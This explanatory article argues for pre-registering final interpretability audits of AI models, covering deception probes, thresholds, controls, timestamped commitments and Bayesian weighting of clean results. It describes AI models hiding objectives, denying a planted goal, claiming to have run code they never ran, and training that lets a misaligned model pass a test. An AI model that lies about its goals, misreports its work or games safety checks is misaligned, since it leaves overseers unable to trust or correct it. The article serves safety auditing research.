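# Pre-registering the final interpretability audit of an AI model

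## What a pre-registered final audit is

A pre-registered final audit is an interpretability audit of a finished AI model, done under rules that the auditors wrote down, with a date others can check, before the model was finished. The auditors examine the model's internal workings as well as its outputs for signs of dangerous aims or behaviour. Their rules are set out in a protocol, which lists the methods, the scores that will raise an alarm, and what follows from each outcome. Medical researchers have recorded their plans in a similar way for decades. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published such a protocol, so the case for doing it rests largely on the medical precedent and on experiments with research models.

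### Training, checkpoints and the audit

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns that text predictor into an assistant with particular habits and values. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, and the developer saves copies along the way, known as checkpoints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them snapshots. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report released with those models in September 2026, the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then judges risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A final audit examines that release candidate, and its result counts towards the decision to deploy.

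Most safety testing looks at what a model does, but a model may have learned what its testers reward. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to do whatever would earn high marks from a reward model, the automated grader that developers use in post-training, and to hide this motive. Then they gave it to four teams who knew only that something was wrong. The model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, such as an omelette, which looks like a quirk from the output alone. Interpretability researchers can also look at the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text, and pick out features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. While the model wrote the recipe, features about the biases of reward models were active, and switching them on and off showed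 that they caused the model to add chocolate. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the training data, which mattered a great deal, so the exercise is weak evidence about how much interpretability adds.

For the 5.1 models, Anthropic used a newer kind of tool that describes in English the activation at one point in a text. In one coding session, the model could not run code, but it reported that its new game strategy had won "in my runs". The tool's descriptions of the activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic ran most of the other evaluations in the card on the final models, but it ran this analysis on an early snapshot, so it was an audit of a checkpoint rather than a final audit.

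### A probe, a threshold and a false alarm

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used about 163,000 labelled transcripts to train probes to detect statements that a model itself treats as false. They then tested the probes on planted-flaw models, which researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden problem. One of these models steered users who asked about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, whenever its instructions marked the user as a business customer. When asked, it denied having this goal. The denial alone doesn't reveal the flaw, because an ordinary model would truthfully give the same answer.

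After the denial, the researchers added a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". A large difference suggests a lie, and the threshold for flagging an answer as a lie is a matter of choice. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold so that 2% of the model's honest answers would score above it. At that threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the lies.

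The detection rate was 94% and the false-alarm rate was 2%. Out of 100 lies and 100 honest denials, we would expect 94 correct alarms, six misses, and two false alarms. Raising the threshold may remove the two false alarms, along with some of the correct ones. Lowering it may add both correct alarms and false ones.

The same model behaved normally when its instructions identified the user as a non-paying customer. It still denied having a hidden goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, no higher than the rate for honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that under those instructions the model takes on a different persona, one that in some sense does not believe it has the goal. They see this as an obstacle to using probes in pre-deployment audits, since an auditor may never bring out the persona that matters.

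Thresholds are also used outside probes. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses one from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. An AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the model's internal readouts connected this awareness to something it did. Anthropic counted scores of 6 or higher, which made up 43% of transcripts. A cutoff of 5 or 7 might have changed the headline figure without any change in the model.

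### What a clean result is for

A clean result is an audit outcome that reports no sign of the problem the auditors looked for. Developers use it as a premise in a longer argument that a model is safe to deploy, so that argument is weaker if the clean result is weaker than it looks. For example, one of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to be present across the company's models without anyone knowing. The report supports this with four claims. Three concern experience with earlier models and the way the company trains. The fourth is that such misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment, the company's own battery of tests and internal inspections. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, adds a separate claim that the model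 could not have undermined the assessment.

The result also arrives after the developer has paid to train the final model and probably planned its launch, and a failed audit means delay, retraining or a restricted release. There is little time between releases. Anthropic made at least five in five months of 2026, each needing an assessment. Its system cards are dated 9 June for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 30 June for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24 July for Claude Opus 5. The 5.1 models followed in September, and the company announced their successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

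Some of those assessments are done in very little time. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the company set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Teams ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours were found only later, during monitored use inside the company. This testing was a check before internal use, not a final audit, but it shows that an assessment done under time pressure can give a clean result and still miss important problems.

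Developers usually write the audit reports themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of the 5.1 models itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who bring in outside assessors can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of the public version often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

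### Trial registration and registered reports

In medicine, the sponsor or lead investigator of a clinical trial enters the plan in a public registry, stating what the trial will test, how, and which outcomes will count. Annals of Health Research's *Clinical Trial Registration*, a typical journal policy, requires a record of at least 24 standard items on ClinicalTrials.gov or a primary register in the World Health Organization's network. *L. Clinical Trials*, part of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), recommends that editors consider a trial for publication only if it was registered at or before the time the first patient consented to enrol. The United States government's rule allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to Columbia University's *FinalRule NIH ICMJE Summary Table*. The registry keeps a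 dated public copy of the plan that anyone can later compare with the published paper, but it does not judge the plan's quality.

A registered report adds peer review of the plan. *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* (Bradley, DeVito and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers send their proposed methods and analysis to a journal before they do the study, so that reviewers can criticise the plan while there is still time to change it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the findings, provided the researchers carry it out properly. The researchers may still run analyses they had not planned, which readers then know to be exploratory. Early acceptance also gives researchers less to gain from an exciting result, since a dull one is just as sure to be published. Pre-registration and registered reports both have a mixed record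 in practice.

### Why the date matters

Suppose auditors register their protocol in March and the model finishes training in May. In March they can choose a strict threshold or a lax one, but they cannot choose one because it lets this model through, since nobody knows yet how the finished model will score. By June they could choose such a threshold and sincerely remember having always meant to use it, so outsiders must be able to check the registration date. ICMJE counts registration from the day the researchers first submitted the entry, not from when they say they settled the plan. Free platforms such as the Open Science Framework will time-stamp any researcher's protocol, so an AI auditor would not need to wait for a special registry.

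Pre-registration gives less protection for an AI model than for a clinical trial. A trial has produced no data before the first patient enrols, but a developer that has been testing checkpoints for weeks has a fair idea of how the last one will behave. Registering the protocol the day before training ends would therefore give little protection, and registering it earlier would give more.

But an earlier date makes the protocol harder to write, because the finished model does not exist yet. A threshold of 0.7 on a probe's score, for example, may mean something different on the finished model than on a March checkpoint. Whether a probe works at all can also depend on the model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that simple deception probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right more than 90% of the time on larger models trained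 to reason step by step.

The usual solution is to register a rule for calculating the number. The Bird Labs experiment, for example, set its threshold so that 2% of the model's honest answers exceeded it. Anyone can apply this rule to a new model, and the auditor cannot influence the threshold as long as the protocol also specifies which honest answers to use.

Some of these choices look minor but can greatly change the result. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave a small language model instructions containing a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a probe to read the true bit from conversations with allies, then scored it on conversations with rivals. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means an exactly reversed ranking. The experiment covered 14 wordings of the instructions,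 with the model's weights unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when Jayabahu refitted the probe for each wording, and from 0.875 to 1.000 when Jayabahu used a single probe, fitted once on a reference wording, for all of them.

On the wording with the widest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, though both had been perfect on the held-out ally conversations that would normally serve as a check. This was a one-word game on a small model, and the gap in a real audit could be far smaller. Still, any auditor moving from a checkpoint to a final model must either refit the probe or keep the old one. Because the two options gave opposite results on the same model here, someone has to choose between them in advance.

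### False discoveries and false all-clears

Scientists developed registration because freedom in analysis tends to produce false findings. Journals favour positive results, and researchers' careers depend on publishing in journals. Researchers who try analyses until one looks significant, a practice known as p-hacking, will eventually find one by chance and can then write up a hypothesis to match it. The standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect is the p-value, and a value of 0.05 or below conventionally counts as a finding. Bradley and colleagues report that 96% of papers using p-values contain at least one that low, and researchers are unlikely to be right that often.

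A safety auditor who has the same freedom, but whose employer wants to release the model, has an incentive to find nothing instead. An auditor of the Bird Labs model might see alarms under the business-customer instructions but not under the others, and settle on the others because they represent more users. The auditor might also raise the threshold after deciding that the alarms so far look like noise, or drop a probe that "isn't working" on this model. The auditor can have a respectable reason for each step without being dishonest, but the outcome is a false all-clear, meaning a clean result on a model that has the problem.

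Interpreting the results leaves as much room for discretion as measuring them. In its review of the early 5.1 snapshot, Anthropic listed cases where the readouts suggested that the model knew it was breaking a rule while describing its action as routine, and concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. That may well be right, but unless a criterion was set before the findings, an outsider cannot work out what would have led to a different verdict. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) made the same complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk, asking what kind of higher score would have crossed the company's threshold when the scores had already risen without crossing it.

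This tendency towards false all-clears is an inference from incentives, and nobody appears to have measured it in AI audits. The worry applies to auditors who work for the developer or hope the developer will hire them again. Academics who audit someone else's model stand to gain from a dramatic discovery, and the teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise succeeded by finding something, so their flexibility might well produce false alarms instead.

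The reversal also affects which error a protocol should guard against most. The 0.05 convention in science limits how often researchers report an effect that isn't there, and a rule that caps a probe's false alarms at 2% does much the same. Neither limits how often a real problem goes undetected. Auditors can estimate the detection rate only by trying their methods on models known to have the problem. On the Bird Labs model, the detection rate at a 2% false-alarm rate was 94% under one set of instructions and 2% under the other.

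## What the protocol has to fix before the model is finished

Almost any choice that the protocol leaves open can lead an auditor to report no problem, so guarding against false all-clears means fixing much more than a threshold. Nobody appears to have published a template for interpretability audits. The closest proposals cover AI evaluations in general, and most of those evaluations score a model's answers without examining its internals. An auditor would have to combine parts of several proposals and write the rest.

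### What existing proposals ask for

The fullest proposal is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, a step-by-step guide to planning and reporting evaluations. It splits the work into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, before they collect any data. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

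The registration can be private or public. Carro and colleagues point out that public registration makes it harder to pass off a finished study as a planned one, because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan, which can't be made once the study has been run. For developers that test many checkpoints, they suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress during training and which the evaluators will save for the final model.

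PREP-Eval is too loose in places for a release audit. Carro and colleagues call deviations "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly. In the analysis phase, evaluators first explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before they run it. That is sensible in research, but an auditor whose employer wants to release the model could use this step to justify a higher threshold. Carro and colleagues also don't cover how to use the results to decide on deployment, since a 1% error rate may be fine for an image classifier and catastrophic for a self-driving car. A final audit exists to inform that decision, so the auditors must write this part themselves. They may also have to write it quickly, and Carro and colleagues warn that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short timelines.

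Draft guidance AI 800-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft sets out practices for defining objectives, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. It concentrates on capabilities, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to give equal weight to reliability.

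The January draft does not seem to have been finalized by early December 2026. NIST's recent updates include no final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, issued *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to the draft. *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is the main question in an audit for hidden aims.

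Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and listed what evaluators should report. The items due before a run include the protocol, the scoring method, held-out data, pilot runs, and checks for contamination and evaluation awareness. But the public cards they built from this list contain only what evaluators usually publish, and leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, which the cards can link to.

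Two other proposals are more useful for the details. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the free choices in behavioural experiments on AI models, from the choice of model and prompt wording to the handling of odd answers and the statistics. To see how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 combinations of them in a test of anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they anchor in reverse. Each extra combination took seconds and cost pennies, and rerunning a probe on saved activations is similarly quick and cheap for an auditor.

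The strictest pre-registration rules come from audits of AI agents that do research. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests whether an agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Auditors give fresh copies of the agent the same starting information without the experimental results, and if any copy reaches the same score, they reject the claim of discovery. Before the original run, the auditors must register the task, model, tools, budgets, selection and stopping rules, and statistical analysis. The paper does not discuss a model's internals, but it directly addresses the risk that auditors will keep trying until they get the answer they want.

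### The claim and the model

The wording of the claim under test determines what a clean result covers. Auditors could register a claim such as "under these 20 sets of instructions, the model does not lie when a user asks whether it has a hidden goal", because no audit could support the claim that a model has no hidden goals of any kind. Registering the wording keeps them from narrowing the claim later, for example by leaving out the Bird Labs model's business customers.

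The auditors also have to define the final model before its file exists. Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact version of the model they test and, for models with public weights, a digital fingerprint of the file. Auditors who register before the file exists can instead write a rule for identifying it. Under one such rule, the audit covers the weights that the developer intends to release, and the developer records their fingerprint before anyone runs an audit method on them. Without a rule like this, a developer with five similar late checkpoints could audit all five and call the one with the best results final.

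Developers may keep adjusting a model after training nominally ends, for instance by doing another round of safety training or compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Either could change a probe's output. The simplest rule is that any change to the weights requires a new audit. A developer that patches its models often might find this impractical, and would then need to list the exempt changes in advance.

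### Methods, prompts and probes

A large model has dozens of layers, and an auditor can attach a probe to any of them. With 40 layers, five possible sets of training examples and three ways of combining the scores of individual words, a single method has 600 versions. Many of them would be defensible, and a few would probably miss a real problem. So the auditors have to register the layer, the training examples, the way they combine scores, and the exact text of every prompt.

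The protocol also needs rules for when the model refuses a question or gives a garbled reply. The auditor can drop the answer, retry the question or count the answer as suspicious. Vaccaro asks researchers to choose between such options in advance because the choice can substantially change the results. If an AI judge grades the readouts, as in Anthropic's scoring of evaluation awareness, the protocol should also specify the judge's version and instructions.

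Vaccaro would also have researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried before settling on one. This matters even more for a final audit, because the auditors can practise on checkpoints. An auditor who tries 15 probes on the April checkpoint and registers the one that fires least has followed every rule about dates, and that probe will probably fire little in May too. A list of the 14 discarded probes would let a reader see this selection.

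The protocol also has to specify whether the auditors will freeze a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint or refit it on the finished model. A frozen probe can't be adjusted, but the finished model may represent the same property differently. A refitted probe accounts for such changes, but refitting requires choices about data, settings and random starting points, so the auditors would have to register the whole training script. If they waited to see both scores before choosing a probe, they could pick the result they preferred. Auditors who can't decide in advance could register both probes and treat an alarm from either as an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

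### Setting a threshold for a model that doesn't exist yet

Auditors can register the threshold as a fixed number, such as 0.7, or as a procedure for setting it, like the one in the Bird Labs experiment. The procedure might be "run the probe on these 1,000 harmless texts and use the 99th percentile", the score that only 10 of them exceed. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrations.

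If the protocol sets the probe's threshold at a fixed number, such as 0.7, the auditors have nothing left to calculate and anyone can easily check it. But a probe's scores depend on the scale of the model's activations, which can shift in the last weeks of training. Harmless answers that scored about 0.4 in March might score 0.75 in May, causing many false alarms. If the scores shrank instead, real lies might never reach 0.7.

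A recipe for setting the threshold adjusts to the finished model and keeps the false-alarm rate close to 1% whatever the scale of the scores. But if the last stage of training makes the model slightly deceptive everywhere, including in its replies to the harmless texts, all the scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and the auditors see no more alarms than before. A fixed threshold would have exposed the shift. A sensible compromise is to register the recipe along with the range where the auditors expect the threshold to land, say 0.5 to 0.8, and to call the audit inconclusive if it lands outside.

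The recipe fixes the threshold only if the list of harmless texts is fixed too. A probe may score fiction and role play as lies, so an auditor could raise the threshold by including plenty of both. The auditors therefore have to register the exact texts, because a description such as "ordinary conversations" leaves them too much choice.

The number of texts also affects how precisely the threshold controls the false-alarm rate. With only 100, the threshold depends on the two highest scores, and the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 5.5%. With 1,000, the plausible range is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

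### Several methods, controls and a stopping rule

Most audits would use more than one method, and how the auditors combine the results can decide the outcome. Suppose an audit has three methods with independent errors, each of which flags 80% of flawed models and 2% of harmless ones.

If one alarm is enough to fail a model, the audit catches 99% of flawed models and wrongly flags about 6% of harmless ones. If all three methods must agree, it catches 51% and almost never raises a false alarm. If two of the three must agree, it catches 90% and wrongly flags about 0.1%. An auditor who saw one alarm out of three could therefore report either a pass or a fail by choosing the rule afterwards. Methods that read the same activations probably miss many of the same cases, so the real figures would be worse.

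Controls are cases where the auditors already know the right answer, such as models with deliberately planted flaws and harmless texts. They prevent auditors from deciding after the fact whether a method worked. Without them, an auditor can accept a probe that detects nothing as a clean result and dismiss one that fires often as broken.

A control tests only the abilities it requires, as Ning and colleagues note. Each of their two main audits included 45 controls in which an agent copied a marker from a file and submitted it. These controls showed that the agents could read and write files, but not how well they could search for a discovery. Planted-flaw models have a similar limit. A flaw that researchers add with brief extra training may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, and researchers can't plant a flaw that nobody has thought of.

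A stopping rule fixes how many conversations the auditors will run and how many times they may repeat the audit. Without one, an auditor who sees a worrying share of alarms can keep adding conversations until the share falls. An auditor can also abandon a run that is going badly, blame a technical fault and start again. Ning and colleagues guard against this with an error budget, which is the total chance of a wrong conclusion that the auditors will accept. The auditors divide the budget among their planned audits in advance, and every audit they start uses up its portion, even if they never finish it.

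The number of attempts also limits how rare a problem the audit can find. After 96 fresh agents failed to reproduce the result in the research-agent audits, Ning and colleagues could conclude with 99% confidence only that the true success rate was below 4.7%. If the true rate had been 1%, there would have been only a 62% chance of seeing at least one success in 96 attempts.

### Who decides, and what follows

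Ning and colleagues assume that the person making a claim may act strategically. In their full scheme, an independent authority approves the question, holds the secret test data and secures the records before the run starts. They have not put that part into practice. They ran their published audits themselves and marked none of them as formally certified.

For a final audit, the equivalent would be a person or committee with the power to stop the release, from outside the team launching the model. The protocol has to name this person or committee because the developer could otherwise pass an unwelcome result from manager to manager until one judged it acceptable.

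The protocol also has to specify which decision follows from each result. Ning and colleagues allow four decisions, which are pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. They recorded part of one audit as inconclusive because a check called for 60 pairs of runs and they could analyse only 59. In another audit, all 60 pairs were usable, but they still recorded the result as inconclusive because the statistics were too uncertain to support a pass.

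The rule for an inconclusive result needs the most careful drafting in a release audit's protocol. If the developer can release the model after an inconclusive result, as it could after a pass, a muddled audit is as useful to it as a clean one and takes less work. The auditors might then have less reason to fix broken equipment or track down missing data. The protocol therefore has to attach a consequence to an inconclusive result, such as a delay or a restricted release.

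Things will still go wrong, so the protocol needs a log of deviations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record each change they make to their procedure during an evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Auditors who do this can't change the procedure silently, but they can still make a bad change and record it.

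A stricter protocol could limit changes once the auditors have seen scores from the finished model. Fixing a typo in a prompt before then does little harm. Afterward, the protocol could allow changes that make the audit harder to pass and rule out any that make it easier. That would probably make some audits fail unnecessarily, and an unforeseen finding may not fit either category.

### Proving the date without publishing the plan

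A developer has good reason to keep its protocol confidential until the audit is over. If the prompts were public, they could end up in the training data, and the model might learn to behave well on exactly those prompts. But outsiders need to know that the protocol existed in March.

The auditors can commit to a protocol without revealing it by publishing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the string. The auditors can publish the string in March and the file in June, or show the file only to a regulator, and whoever receives the file can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The auditors should add some random characters to the file before hashing it, because if it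 contained only a threshold between 0 and 1, an outsider could hash every likely value until one matched.

The string also needs a trustworthy date. An independent timestamping service can sign the hash together with the current time without seeing the file. A public registry makes it harder for the auditors to quietly withdraw the entry. Some registries also let researchers keep a registered plan hidden until they choose to release it, as Carro and colleagues describe for the Open Science Framework.

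PRML is a small open-source tool that combines these steps for AI evaluations. Its developer, who runs the Estonian company Falsify, describes it in a funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors back projects. An evaluator fills in nine fields before a test, and the software hashes the file and obtains a timestamp from an independent authority. The evaluator can also add the hash to Rekor, a public log. Afterwards anyone can check the receipt on their own computer and get a result of "pass", "fail" or "tampered".

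The developer claims only that a receipt proves someone set the threshold before the test. The result may still be wrong. PRML also can't yet connect a receipt to the run that followed it, so an auditor could register one test and carry out another. Closing this gap is the largest item in the developer's $30,000 plan.

Timestamps have two further weaknesses. First, an auditor could register ten protocols with different thresholds and later reveal the one that gives a pass. All ten timestamps would be genuine, so outsiders would notice only if a registry showed how many protocols the auditor had filed. Second, a timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date but doesn't show whether it existed earlier. If the hash of the final weights is dated May, the developer might still have finished the model in February and tested it before registering the protocol. To rule this out, outsiders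 would need training logs or a witness inside the company.

Some auditors may not need any of this. An assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing, and PRML's developer calls this the best objection so far. If an outside assessor and the model's developer both hold a signed copy of the plan, neither can easily change it alone. The public still has to trust that they did not agree to change it together.

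The pitch also contains a good example of a disclosed deviation. The developer had set 1 December 2026 as a deadline for finding outside users, then moved it to 1 February 2027 and widened the definition of success. A dated correction on the page gives the old test, the new one and the reason for the change, so readers can see that the new test is easier to meet.

### A worked protocol

In an invented example, a developer expects to finish a model in May and registers its protocol in March. The claim is that the finished model does not lie about having a hidden goal under any of 20 registered sets of instructions. The auditors will hold ten conversations under each set, 200 in all, and ask about hidden goals in every one. They will use one probe, refitted on the finished model with a registered script, and set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 1,000 registered harmless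 conversations.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless model will set off about two alarms in 200 conversations, so the auditors count seven or more as a fail. If the conversations are independent, a harmless model reaches seven about 0.4% of the time. That could rise to about 7%, because the 1% rate is an estimate from 1,000 harmless conversations and the true rate could plausibly be 1.8%.

A threshold of seven flagged conversations is low enough to catch a flaw that appears under only one of the 20 sets of instructions, because a probe as good as the Bird Labs one should flag about nine of the ten conversations under that set. With five conversations per set, it would flag about five, so the auditors would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

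The controls are ten copies of the finished model with planted flaws. In March, a separate team writes the recipes for ten hidden goals, which the audit team does not see. In May, it trains each copy a little further to give it one of the goals. The auditors then put every copy through the same 200 conversations and the same threshold recipe, and flag any copy that sets off seven alarms. If they flag fewer than eight of the ten, the audit does not count as evidence of safety. A copy whose training fails counts as a miss.

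A method that detects 90% of such models will clear this bar 93% of the time. One that detects 50% will clear it 5.5% of the time, since 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses contain at least eight hits. The bar is less useful for distinguishing methods with detection rates between these. A method with an 80% detection rate clears it 68% of the time, and one with a 70% rate clears it 38% of the time.

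Using 20 planted-flaw models and requiring 16 hits would better separate strong methods from weak ones. A method that detects each flaw 90% of the time would pass 96% of the time, a 70% method 24% and a 50% method 0.6%. But the developer would have to train ten more models during the busiest weeks before a launch.

Repeated attempts would undo much of this protection. If the auditors could start again whenever the controls failed, the method with a 50% detection rate would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An error budget would offset this by making each attempt harder to pass. Requiring nine hits out of ten every time would bring that chance back down to about 5%, but the good method would then pass a given attempt only 74% of the time. The developer in this example therefore allows just one repeat and requires nine hits on it.

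The last choice is how to treat a finished model that sets off seven alarms in an audit whose controls have failed. The protocol counts this case as a fail. The failed controls show that the probe misses too many flaws, so an absence of alarms would be uninformative, but they do not show that the alarms it raises are false. A committee outside the launch team applies the rule in the table.

| Outcome | What leads to it | What follows |
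|---|---|---|
| Pass | At most six alarms on the finished model, at least eight of ten planted-flaw models flagged (nine on a repeat), and every registered check complete | The developer may cite the clean result in its case for release, for the registered claim only |
| Fail | Seven or more alarms on the finished model, whatever the controls show | The committee stops the release, and any retrained model needs a newly registered audit |
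| Inconclusive | At most six alarms, but too few planted-flaw models flagged, a threshold outside its registered range, or a check missing | The developer may not cite the audit as evidence of safety, and must either use its one repeat or limit the release to a small group of monitored users |

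## What probability theory says about fixed and flexible audits

The weight a clean result deserves depends on the audit's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the probability, before the audit, that the model is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these numbers. It also shows how an audit loses value as evidence when the auditors choose its rules after seeing the results.

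### The weight of a clean result

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about alignment training, summarises a simple example that Matt MacDermott gave in 2025. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

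Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models this way. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too, because the test misses one in ten misaligned models. Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%. A fail lowers it from 10% to about 1%, since only 10 of the 820 models that fail are aligned.

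The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of alignment are 1 to 9. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, measures the weight of the clean result separately from anyone's starting opinion. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often real training runs produce aligned models, but people who disagree about that can still use the same ratio. After this pass, someone who started at 50% should go to 90%, and someone who started at 1% should go to about 8%.

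For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is the share of harmless models that pass divided by the share of flawed models that pass, here 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Removing every false alarm would raise the ratio only to 10, and a pass would then raise the probability that the model is harmless to 53%. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% instead would raise the ratio to 90 and the probability to 91%. Raising a threshold to remove a few false alarms is therefore a poor trade if it also loses many detections.

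### Five analyses of the same model

Now suppose the auditors have five analyses, each as accurate as MacDermott's test, with independent errors. If they can report the cleanest of the five, a model needs only one clean result to pass. All five flag a misaligned model only 59% of the time (0.9^5), so it passes the other 41%. An aligned model almost always passes. Out of 1,000 models, about 100 aligned and 369 misaligned ones pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 21%.

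If any alarm means failure, a misaligned model passes once in 100,000 attempts, so a pass is close to proof that the model is aligned. But an aligned model passes only 59% of the time, so the developer rejects 41 of every 100 aligned models. Requiring at least three clean results out of five is a much better trade-off, as the table shows.

| Rule for passing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Probability of alignment after a pass | Same, if the analyses copy each other half the time |
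|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis, named in advance, is clean | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one of five is clean | over 99.9% | 41% | 21% | 29% |
| At least three of five are clean | 99% | 0.9% | 93% | 66% |
| All five are clean | 59% | 0.001% | 99.98% | 62% |

Real analyses often share mistakes, so the last column covers a case where the results of all five match one another for half of the models and are independent for the other half.

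If the analyses always agreed, every rule would give 50%. Correlation between analyses therefore reduces both the harm a flexible auditor can do and the protection a strict rule provides. When half the results are copies, requiring five clean results is slightly worse than requiring three, because shared blind spots let about 5% of misaligned models through under either rule and the stricter rule rejects many more good models.

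The last three rows of the table use the same methods, prompts and thresholds. A protocol that listed all five analyses but not the rule for combining them would leave almost entirely open how much evidence a pass provides.

Readers' conclusions also depend on what they know about the auditor's choices. If four analyses raise alarms and the auditor publishes only the fifth, which doesn't, a reader who takes the report at face value will put the probability of alignment at 50%. A reader who knows that the auditor always reports the cleanest of five will put it at 21%, and one who sees all five results will put it at about 1 in 6,600. Complete disclosure would work as well as registration here if readers could be sure that it was complete, but they usually can't tell how many analyses an auditor ran.

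The number of possible analyses grows quickly because small choices combine. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a 2011 simulation by Simmons and colleagues of five liberties that psychology researchers commonly take, such as adding participants or dropping one of three conditions. Together, these raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%, compared with about 23% for five independent tests.

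Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, treat the reader's ignorance as the main problem. In their example, a hypothesis starts with a 10% chance of being true, and a study would support it 80% of the time if it were. If readers know that the study would support a false hypothesis only 1% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to 90%. If they know only that this rate is between 1% and 100%, the result raises it to 22%. If the rate is 20%, a positive result raises the probability to 31% for readers who know the rate and to 15% for those who know only that it is at least 20%.

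Peikert and colleagues average the final probabilities over all the possible rates. The more usual way to apply Bayes' rule is to average the rates first, which lowers their 22% to 15%. Suppose a reader of MacDermott's test knows only that misaligned models pass between 10% and 100% of the time. By the usual method, a pass raises that reader's probability that the model is aligned from 10% to about 15%. A registered protocol can be worth having even if it isn't strict. If the auditors register a rule that one clean result out of five is enough, and stick to it, the probability after a pass is still 21%.

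### Retraining until a model passes

MacDermott argues that a developer who trains a new model whenever the old one fails is doing something different from an auditor who tries new analyses, provided that the developer keeps the test out of training.

MacDermott compares two ways to use the test. In one, the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass the test while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change. The developer then ends up with a model that passes whether or not it is aligned, and the probability of alignment stays at about 10%.

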